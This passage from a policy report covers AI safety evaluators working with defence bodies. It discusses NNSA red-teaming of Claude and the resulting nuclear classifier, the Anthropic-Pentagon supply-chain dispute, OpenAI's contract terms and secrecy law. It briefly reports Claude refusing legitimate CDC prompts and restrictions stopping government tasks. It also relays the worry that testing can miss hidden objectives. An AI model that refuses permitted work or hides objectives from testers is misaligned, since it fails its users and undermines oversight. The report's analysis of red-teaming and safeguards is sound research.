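Who runs the test inside the defence body also matters. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having the Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell red-team models before purchase. But the Pentagon set up that cell to deliver AI faster, and officials said the medical exercise complemented its efforts to "hasten the adoption" of the technology. A unit that succeeds by fielding systems quickly is poorly placed to judge whether to delay one. Outside testers would do better to report to whoever is responsible for accidents.

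Researchers should test the people who use the model as well as the model itself. The Federation of American Scientists describes a DARPA programme on AI for air combat in which experienced test pilots could override the system and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testers who red-teamed only the software would have missed this. An analyst who trusts a summary too much has the opposite problem, which testers can find only by watching analysts work.

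### Joint work on a shared danger

Sometimes each side knows something that the other needs. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, knows which questions would help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see what people ask them but has to protect its users' privacy.

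NNSA began red-teaming Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top-secret environment. After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, classified at a level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into worrying and harmless ones. To test the classifier without exposing secrets or private conversations, Anthropic made up prompts based on NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

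The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since all its errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (0.052 × 0.73 ≈ 0.038). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of making no errors on 80 of them.

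This matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations are worrying, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest (both figures are invented). It would catch about 95 worrying conversations and flag 999 harmless ones, or more than ten false alarms for each worrying conversation caught. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it did produce false alarms, including some for conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

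NNSA did not see users' conversations, and Anthropic did not see the secret information behind the warning signs. Outsiders have to trust both. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told *Wired* that the exercise was security theatre. She argued that if Claude had never been trained on secret nuclear data, its failure to reveal any proved little. This is a fair criticism of the red-teaming, but it applies less to the classifier, which looks for people trying to build weapons whether or not Claude could help them much.

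This case probably gives a safety team the least to regret of the AI cases so far. The work produced a safeguard for a civilian product, almost every government recognises the danger, and Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body. The work also served the company's interests, as Anthropic later cited the classifier when it sought a wider partnership with the Energy Department. But on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use, according to KALW (2026). It is unclear what happened to the nuclear work.

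A newer project tests AI models on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, have had a research agreement since February 2025. Its first product is DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale has tried on about 30 models. The best models answered about 67% of the questions accurately. The more worrying result, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), is that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

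Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. By the strict definition of independence, Scale gave up some of its freedom to choose what to study, though it could still publish overall results. Scale keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. This is a sound reason for secrecy, and an organisation can accept it and still disclose how it wrote the questions and scored the answers.

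### Exchanging evidence while disagreeing

The two sides can work together without agreeing. Airwars, a British nonprofit, began collecting local reports of civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2014, when a US-led coalition went to war with Islamic State. The coalition acknowledged no civilian deaths until May 2015. Airwars published its own count and sent its cases to the coalition's investigators, who compared them with strike records Airwars could not see. Airwars became one of the coalition's main outside sources of allegations.

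In late 2020 the coalition gave Airwars the locations of about 340 incidents it had confirmed, so that families and researchers could match strikes to particular houses. By 2021 it had acknowledged at least 1,417 civilian deaths, but Airwars put the toll at 8,000 or more. Coalition officials objected that Airwars's sources included unverified social media posts and that many allegations matched no recorded strike. *New York Times* reporters visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq and concluded in 2017 that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition admitted. So the coalition's records were an unreliable way to check Airwars's count.

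The exchange narrowed the disagreement without ending it, and Airwars kept its credibility because its count never depended on the coalition's approval. A safety organisation could similarly collect reports of military AI failures from public sources, send them to the defence ministry for comment, and publish both its own findings and the ministry's reply. These failures would be harder to find than a bombed house, which the neighbours can see, because a bad summary on a classified network may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

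The American case also shows how easily such gains can be lost. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and opened a centre to study it, partly in response to years of work by groups like Airwars and CIVIC. By March 2025 the press was reporting that a new administration planned to close the centre.

### What the state testing bodies do now

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States give several of these kinds of help at once. A nonprofit that shares a test with either should know who else may use the test.

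The British institute concentrates on "serious AI risks with security implications". In a statement to UK Parliament, Peter Kyle gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, and left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. The institute's joint work with Dstl is about the risks of advanced AI models, and its published remit does not include testing Britain's own weapons. But it has close ties to the security services. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke in 2025 of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", as DIGIT reported, and its interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. In May 2026 the institute agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on tracking how advanced AI could be used in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address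 fast-moving AI security risks* (2026).

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its remit then included developing evaluation methods and carrying out evaluations with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, but added "we're not going to regulate it". Under its latest name, the center is still industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI, according to NIST. Its leadership depends on the administration. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had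 finished joining (Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

The NSA, an intelligence agency, is now responsible for some of the most sensitive AI testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models, and the NSA's director writes the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for access up to 30 days before they release them to a first group of trusted users. The scheme is voluntary, but the NSA wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

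The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors, since they have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. But these centres work under Pentagon contracts, so they would not be independent of the defence side. They would only partly reassure a company that fears an unfair verdict from the NSA.

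A nonprofit that gives a test to a state institute can't assume the test will stay there. The nonprofit can ask in writing whether the institute will pass the test to military or intelligence agencies, and can publish the test if it would rather make it available to everyone.

### Embedding staff with the user

The best-documented case of embedding civilian researchers with soldiers went badly. From 2007, the US Army's Human Terrain System attached small teams that included social scientists to combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq. The teams interviewed local people and briefed commanders on who held influence in a district, what its people were quarrelling about and what they needed. The programme cost about $726 million before the Army ended it in 2014.

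Defenders of the US Army's Human Terrain System believed that better understanding of local people would save lives. Colonel Martin Schweitzer, whose brigade received the first team in Afghanistan, credited it with a 60% fall in his unit's combat operations. He had no similar brigade without a team for comparison, so the figure is only one commander's impression. Researchers at the National Defense University later found that most commanders they studied valued their teams. Attacks in 2008 killed three of the programme's social scientists, Michael Bhatia and Paula Loyd in Afghanistan and Nicole Suveges in Iraq.

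The American Anthropological Association's executive board condemned the programme in October 2007. It pointed out that a villager questioned by a researcher accompanied by armed soldiers can't freely refuse to talk, and may not understand whom the researcher works for. The researcher owes loyalty to both the brigade and the people interviewed, and the brigade could use what those people say to choose targets. The board also feared for anthropologists elsewhere, whom people might mistake for military agents, even though few of the programme's staff were anthropologists.

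A commission of the association reached a similar conclusion in 2009 after a longer inquiry. It found that the work "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology" when military missions determine the research, nobody outside reviews it and the researchers collect data in a war zone. The programme's managers denied that it gathered intelligence for targeting. But they could not show that a brigade's intelligence officers would never use the teams' reports that way, and a promise about the purpose of research offers little protection if a commander can read the notes.

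The commission did not condemn all work with the military. In a 2007 report, it had neither endorsed nor opposed such work in general and had asked anthropologists to consider the circumstances of each job. Teaching officers Afghan history in a classroom raises few of the problems that arose in the villages.

Consent is less of a problem for AI evaluators, because they would usually study software and its military users, who can at least complain to their superiors. The people whom the software might identify as targets can't consent, but that is also true when an evaluator tests a targeting system from a distance. Divided loyalty is the closer parallel. An evaluator who sat with officers using AI to suggest targets would see things that no laboratory test could show, such as officers approving suggestions within seconds late in a long shift. But eventually one of them would ask her whether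 a suggestion looked right. If she answered, she would be helping to choose a target, and she would later have to judge a process she had taken part in.

An evaluator embedded in a military unit should study the system without ruling on individual outputs, report to someone outside the unit, and leave after a fixed period. Developers have started to accept closer arrangements. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, provides for safety researchers with security clearances, and a company that supplies the system may need people on hand to repair it. A small nonprofit has less reason to embed its staff. It could watch a realistic exercise using unclassified documents, see many of the same human errors, and publish what it saw. Embedding makes sense only for studying a serious failure that doesn't appear outside live use, and the nonprofit should be able to describe that failure before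 it applies for a clearance.

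## Setting limits on use in the agreement

A safety organisation will probably want to rule out some uses of whatever help it gives. For instance, the nonprofit that red-teams the ministry's summarising model may not want the ministry to reuse its tests when choosing a model for targeting. Most of the evidence about such limits comes from AI developers, who have negotiated them with the Pentagon and, in Anthropic's case, fought over them in two courts.

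### Four ways to limit use

A supplier can write limits on use into the contract, and can end the contract or sue if the customer breaks them. But the supplier has to learn of the breach first, and it usually won't if the breach happens on a classified network, which only people with security clearances can enter. Even if the supplier finds out and sues, the US government can ask a judge to keep secret evidence out of the case.

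Many suppliers also have a usage policy, a list of banned uses that customers accept when they take the product. The supplier writes the policy and can usually revise it, so a defence body may worry that the rules will change during a war. Anthropic had a special version for national security work. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The firms whose platforms the Pentagon used to access Claude had agreed to this policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

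Technical safeguards can stop a forbidden use as it happens. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier that flags or blocks them. But neither method can reliably identify what a request is for. Phone records given to a model to summarise look much the same whether the phone belongs to a foreign spy or an American protester. Safeguards also block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had to arrange an exception.

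On a classified network, a supplier may be unable to see a safeguard's results. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not block a request. A supplier that runs the model on its own cloud servers keeps more control than one that hands over a copy, but it still needs staff with security clearances to review what the system flags.

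Cleared staff can notice things that software misses, because they can ask an officer why he wants a list of names. But they see only what the defence body shows them, and they depend on it for their clearances. They can complain to a cleared superior or an inspector general, but giving classified details to a newspaper is a crime.

A supplier therefore needs both a right to object and some way of knowing when to object. Anthropic had that right but almost no way of knowing when to use it.

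### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret projects. The company won its Pentagon contract in July 2025. The usage policy was in force throughout, and the district court found that Pentagon officials had not treated it as a security risk.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let the government use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself.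 He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Negotiations continued, mostly by email, while both sides stated their views publicly. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never give any of them a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from defense systems on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

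Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders to the company.

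Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The courts then disagreed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend a parallel designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one.

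On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the ruling would govern how the Pentagon treats every defence contractor, because no other court can revisit it (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

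### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders who plan around an AI system need it to work when the fighting starts. In the four-page memorandum behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. The appeals court's majority shared this worry. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's reference to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

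Michael had two incidents in mind. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Then, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Still, an officer who heard about both incidents could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic might object during the next raid.

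The Pentagon also argued that it could not find hidden limits by testing. At a hearing in July, government lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials can't evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A developer could build its own moral judgements into the next version, and the Pentagon's testers might miss them. AI safety researchers can't easily dismiss this argument, since many of them also say that testing can miss hidden objectives.

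Another reason concerns who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in the appeals case, makes this argument more calmly. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

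Finally, Michael cited Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations. He thought the company was using them for publicity and had become increasingly hostile in the press, so the Pentagon could no longer trust it.

The argument about interruptions is strongest against limits that require a supplier's decision during an operation or that a supplier can enforce on its own. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy in that way. By the summer the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. But there was still some risk of interruption. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

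It is harder to see why the Pentagon needed to designate Anthropic when it could have stopped buying Claude. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The majority answered that contractors had also built Claude into their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth could order a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That justifies excluding Claude from Pentagon work, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it for anything else.

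### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10, the part of US law on the armed forces, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Only the D.C. Circuit can review actions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

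Lin, who heard the case under the older law, found that Anthropic was not an adversary and found no evidence in the record that it would sabotage its models. The Pentagon tests each model before deployment, and a deployed model does not change until someone replaces it. The government also admitted making procedural errors.

The result under the 2018 law depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, used a neutral dictionary definition, roughly "to control skilfully". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive, and Anthropic counted as one because it trains each new version of Claude to decline certain tasks. The company replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority noted that the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, which Anthropic could shape.

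Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took it to mean deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a restriction in a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority has turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure American suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that what Congress said at the time points to a different kind of threat.

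Both courts could be right about the designations because they applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the difference between the laws doesn't explain. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years, and that nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

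The majority drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints an extract in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won Pentagon business. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Henderson did not decide this question. The evidence may never settle it, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement.

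The judges also disagreed about notice. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. The majority found that a later chance was enough, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March and Hegseth considered Anthropic's reply before rejecting it in June.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation, as well as Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. If the September ruling stands, a supplier that can build its limits into its product may be a supply-chain risk even when it states those limits openly and honestly.

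### OpenAI's terms line by line

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI also published what it called the relevant contract language, which is narrower than the red lines. The table lists the published terms in order, followed by the changes that OpenAI announced on 2 March.

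| Published term | What it rules out | Where it leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | Unlawful uses | This is the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic refused |
| The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Only what existing rules forbid | The Pentagon writes its own policy |
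| It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Only what existing rules forbid | Decisions for which no rule requires a human |
| Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through the testing in Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Fielding such systems untested, which the directive already forbids | Any system that passes |
| Intelligence work will follow the Fourth Amendment, surveillance law and Pentagon directives | Only what existing rules forbid | Anything those rules permit |
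| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Probably only what existing rules forbid | Monitoring with some constraint |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | Only what the law forbids | Any exception in the law |
| 2 March: no intentional use for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" | Deliberate surveillance of Americans at home | Accidental collection, and foreigners |
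| 2 March: this covers deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought | A practice that existing law may well permit | Tracking that nobody intended |
| 2 March: no use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement | All use by those agencies | OpenAI reports this as an assurance and does not quote a clause |

Apart from the opening permission, almost every line of the original text repeats a rule that already bound the Pentagon. Repeating the rules still has some value, because OpenAI can end the contract over a breach that it might otherwise have had no standing to complain about. But it does not create a red line, meaning a use that OpenAI will never permit. Directive 3000.09, for example, lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own, provided people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of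 force.

The March amendment went further by forbidding deliberate tracking of people through purchased personal data, whether or not it is legal. American agencies have bought such data from commercial brokers instead of seeking a warrant, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did this with phone location data. An AI model could combine many such purchases into a detailed record of someone's life. Amodei had feared something close to this when he wrote that the law had not kept up. A Pentagon lawyer might still argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" weakens the ban.

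On 2 March the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit on surveillance that resembles one of Anthropic's red lines, and on 3 March it designated Anthropic. So surveillance was probably not the main obstacle by then. The companies still differed over weapons, because Anthropic wanted a ban on lethal autonomous warfare even if Pentagon policy allowed it. They also presented their positions differently. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's general rule and negotiated an exception, whereas Anthropic publicly rejected the rule.

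### The critics' reading and OpenAI's reply

Amodei was the harshest early critic. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which the press later obtained, he called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and he wrote before the March amendment. But his objection to the all-lawful-uses clause doesn't depend on his motives, because if the law permits a use that OpenAI calls a red line, the original contract does too.

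OpenAI replies that the contract is only one layer of protection. The company keeps full control of its "safety stack", meaning the refusals, classifiers and other safeguards around the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board, so its model cannot power one. This is a good argument about a drone that must keep fighting after losing its radio link, but it is weaker for a system in which a model on a server picks the targets and sends them to simpler weapons.

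OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes by the government would not loosen its limits. The published wording supports this only in part. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but it also refers, without a date, to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires". The wording lacks a sentence saying which version applies, so OpenAI could argue that this means the policy of February 2026, and the Pentagon could argue that it means the policy on the day of use.

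OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers will work with the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It says these researchers will help improve the systems over time and provide additional assurance. The published contract language does not mention them, so it gives them no right to read the logs, stop a use, or report to anyone outside the Pentagon and the company. In military writing, a human "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens. OpenAI's researchers may not have that power, and if they did, they would have the veto that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic.

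They could notice a forbidden use and tell OpenAI's cleared managers, who could complain to the Pentagon or end the contract. That is more than Anthropic had. OpenAI also says it can run and update its own classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines. If those classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic did, since Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from a supplier that had agreed to the clause, which suggests the Pentagon cared at least as much about who had the final say as about the technical risk.

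### Eight suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight firms to provide AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The phrase limits use to what the law allows but doesn't name any forbidden uses. A firm could still negotiate an exception, as OpenAI had, but outsiders can't tell from the phrase whether any did. Suppliers may also have little room to negotiate over the president's demands of them in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, because the officials they bargain with may have no power to waive those demands.

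Having eight suppliers largely addresses the Pentagon's worry about interruptions. If one model refuses a task or one company withdraws, a commander can switch to another, provided someone has prepared for the change. Having more suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, as in the earlier example of the ten evaluators. Anthropic lost a great deal by refusing, and its refusal did not prevent the uses of AI it objected to. The refusal did make the terms public, and OpenAI's surveillance amendment followed within days, though nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the refusal contributed.

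### Clauses for a small safety organisation

A small evaluator has no model to withhold and could not afford seven months of litigation in two federal courts. But the Pentagon's main objection, that a limit on use could make a system fail in the middle of an operation, does not apply to limits on how a ministry may use a test report. The evaluator should point this out early.

It also has things that the ministry wants and can't simply take. It can set conditions on how the ministry uses its name, and it can refuse to update its tests for new models. It can also decide what to hand over. For instance, it could share a report on the faults it found but keep the full set of tests, which the ministry could reuse on a targeting system.

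Before discussing wording, the evaluator should ask whether the ministry thinks any standard AI terms apply. Hegseth's January order covers contracts "through which AI services are procured", and an official might apply it to a testing contract. The evaluator should also avoid leaving software on a classified network that it can update or switch off remotely. The September ruling concerned information technology products that a supplier could manipulate, which do not include written reports.

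The table is a checklist of clauses on use. Publication rights need separate clauses. The last column matters most, because a limit is worth little when the evaluator would never find out if the ministry broke it.

| Clause | Possible wording | How the evaluator would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "This work covers version 3 of the system, for summarising intelligence reports." | It would see requests for other work |
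| Forbidden use | "The ministry will not use the tests or report to develop, choose or approve a system that selects targets, even where the law permits it." | It probably wouldn't, without the next two clauses |
| Change of use | "The ministry will give 60 days' written notice before using the work for any other purpose." | A named official signs a statement each year that nothing has changed |
| Inspection | "Two cleared members of the evaluator's staff may examine records of use every six months." | They would see it, if the records are complete |
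| Fixed rules | "References to law and policy mean those in force on the date of signature." | It can compare the published rules, though some may be secret |
| Contractors | "Anyone who receives the work from the ministry must first accept these limits in writing." | It receives a copy of each acceptance |
| Use of name | "The ministry will describe the work publicly only in the words in Annex A. The evaluator may correct any other description." | It would read it in the press |
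| No operational role | "The evaluator will not approve or veto individual operations." | Its own staff would receive the request |
| No new terms | "Later policies do not change this agreement unless both parties sign." | The ministry would have to ask |
| Disputes | "The parties will talk privately for 30 days, then go to a cleared arbitrator whom both have named in advance." | Either party can start the process |
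| Withdrawal | "Either party may end the work on 60 days' notice. The evaluator will complete a handover, and the ministry will not hold the withdrawal against it in other awards." | It would see the handover; unfair treatment later is hard to prove |

The clause on operations is a concession that gives up little. It removes the fear that Michael described after his December meeting, and it protects the evaluator's staff from being asked to approve a strike. The notice period also helps, because a ministry with 60 days to find another tester can't easily claim that the evaluator might abandon it in a crisis.

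If the ministry will accept only a few of these clauses, the evaluator should insist on those covering scope, use of its name and withdrawal, because it can detect most breaches of them itself and respond without going to court. The ban on targeting is also worth asking for, and a refusal would be informative. But an evaluator that could not accept its tests being used for targeting shouldn't rely on the ban, because it can't check whether the ministry is complying. It should keep the tests and hand over only the results, or turn down the work.

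## Protecting findings from secrecy and from the funder

An evaluator that has limited what a ministry may do with its report still needs to tell other people what it found. A defence body can block disclosure under secrecy laws that carry prison sentences. The evaluator's own managers can also block it, without any formal rule, if they know which findings the funder would rather not see.

### How secrecy reaches a researcher

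US officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. They can generally classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. This rule generally leaves an evaluator's own tests of a public model unclassified, but officials can classify a report that the evaluator writes for the Pentagon about a Pentagon system. They may even classify a collection of public facts if together the facts reveal something new. Classification usually lasts ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, by which time the AI model would be out of date.

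Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An evaluator that asks a chatbot how to build a nuclear bomb and gets a good answer could therefore create secret information without any contact with the government.

A researcher who receives a security clearance must sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also accept prepublication review, which lets an agency read, delay or cut what they write on related subjects. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it. In Britain, a government contractor who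 makes a damaging disclosure about defence can go to prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989, even if the disclosure was in the public interest.

These duties still apply after a researcher changes jobs. Someone who spends three months red-teaming a classified model, then returns to public research on the same kind of failure, has to remember where each of her ideas came from. An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping a small cleared team apart from its other researchers, though the others then can't check the team's work. METR already protects AI companies' secrets in a similar way (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached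 nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held military secrets would attract more capable attackers.

Officials can also restrict unclassified information. They may label it "controlled unclassified information", which the evaluator then can't publish freely. Export law restricts private sharing too, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it, even if both people are in the United States. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for drones and let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student take part. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

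### The protection for fundamental research

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and some wanted to restrict papers that contained nothing secret. President Reagan settled the argument in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Its central rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the agency should classify the work, and it should not restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides for it. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, not proprietary research or product development.

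The Bush administration confirmed in November 2001 that the directive still applied, and the Pentagon issued a memorandum on how to follow it in 2010. No later president appears to have revoked it, so it is probably still policy in December 2026. But it is an instruction to government agencies, and a researcher can't easily enforce it in court. It also makes an exception for statutes, so export law still applies. The government has also been rewriting its purchasing rules since 2025, so a researcher should rely on the wording of her own contract.

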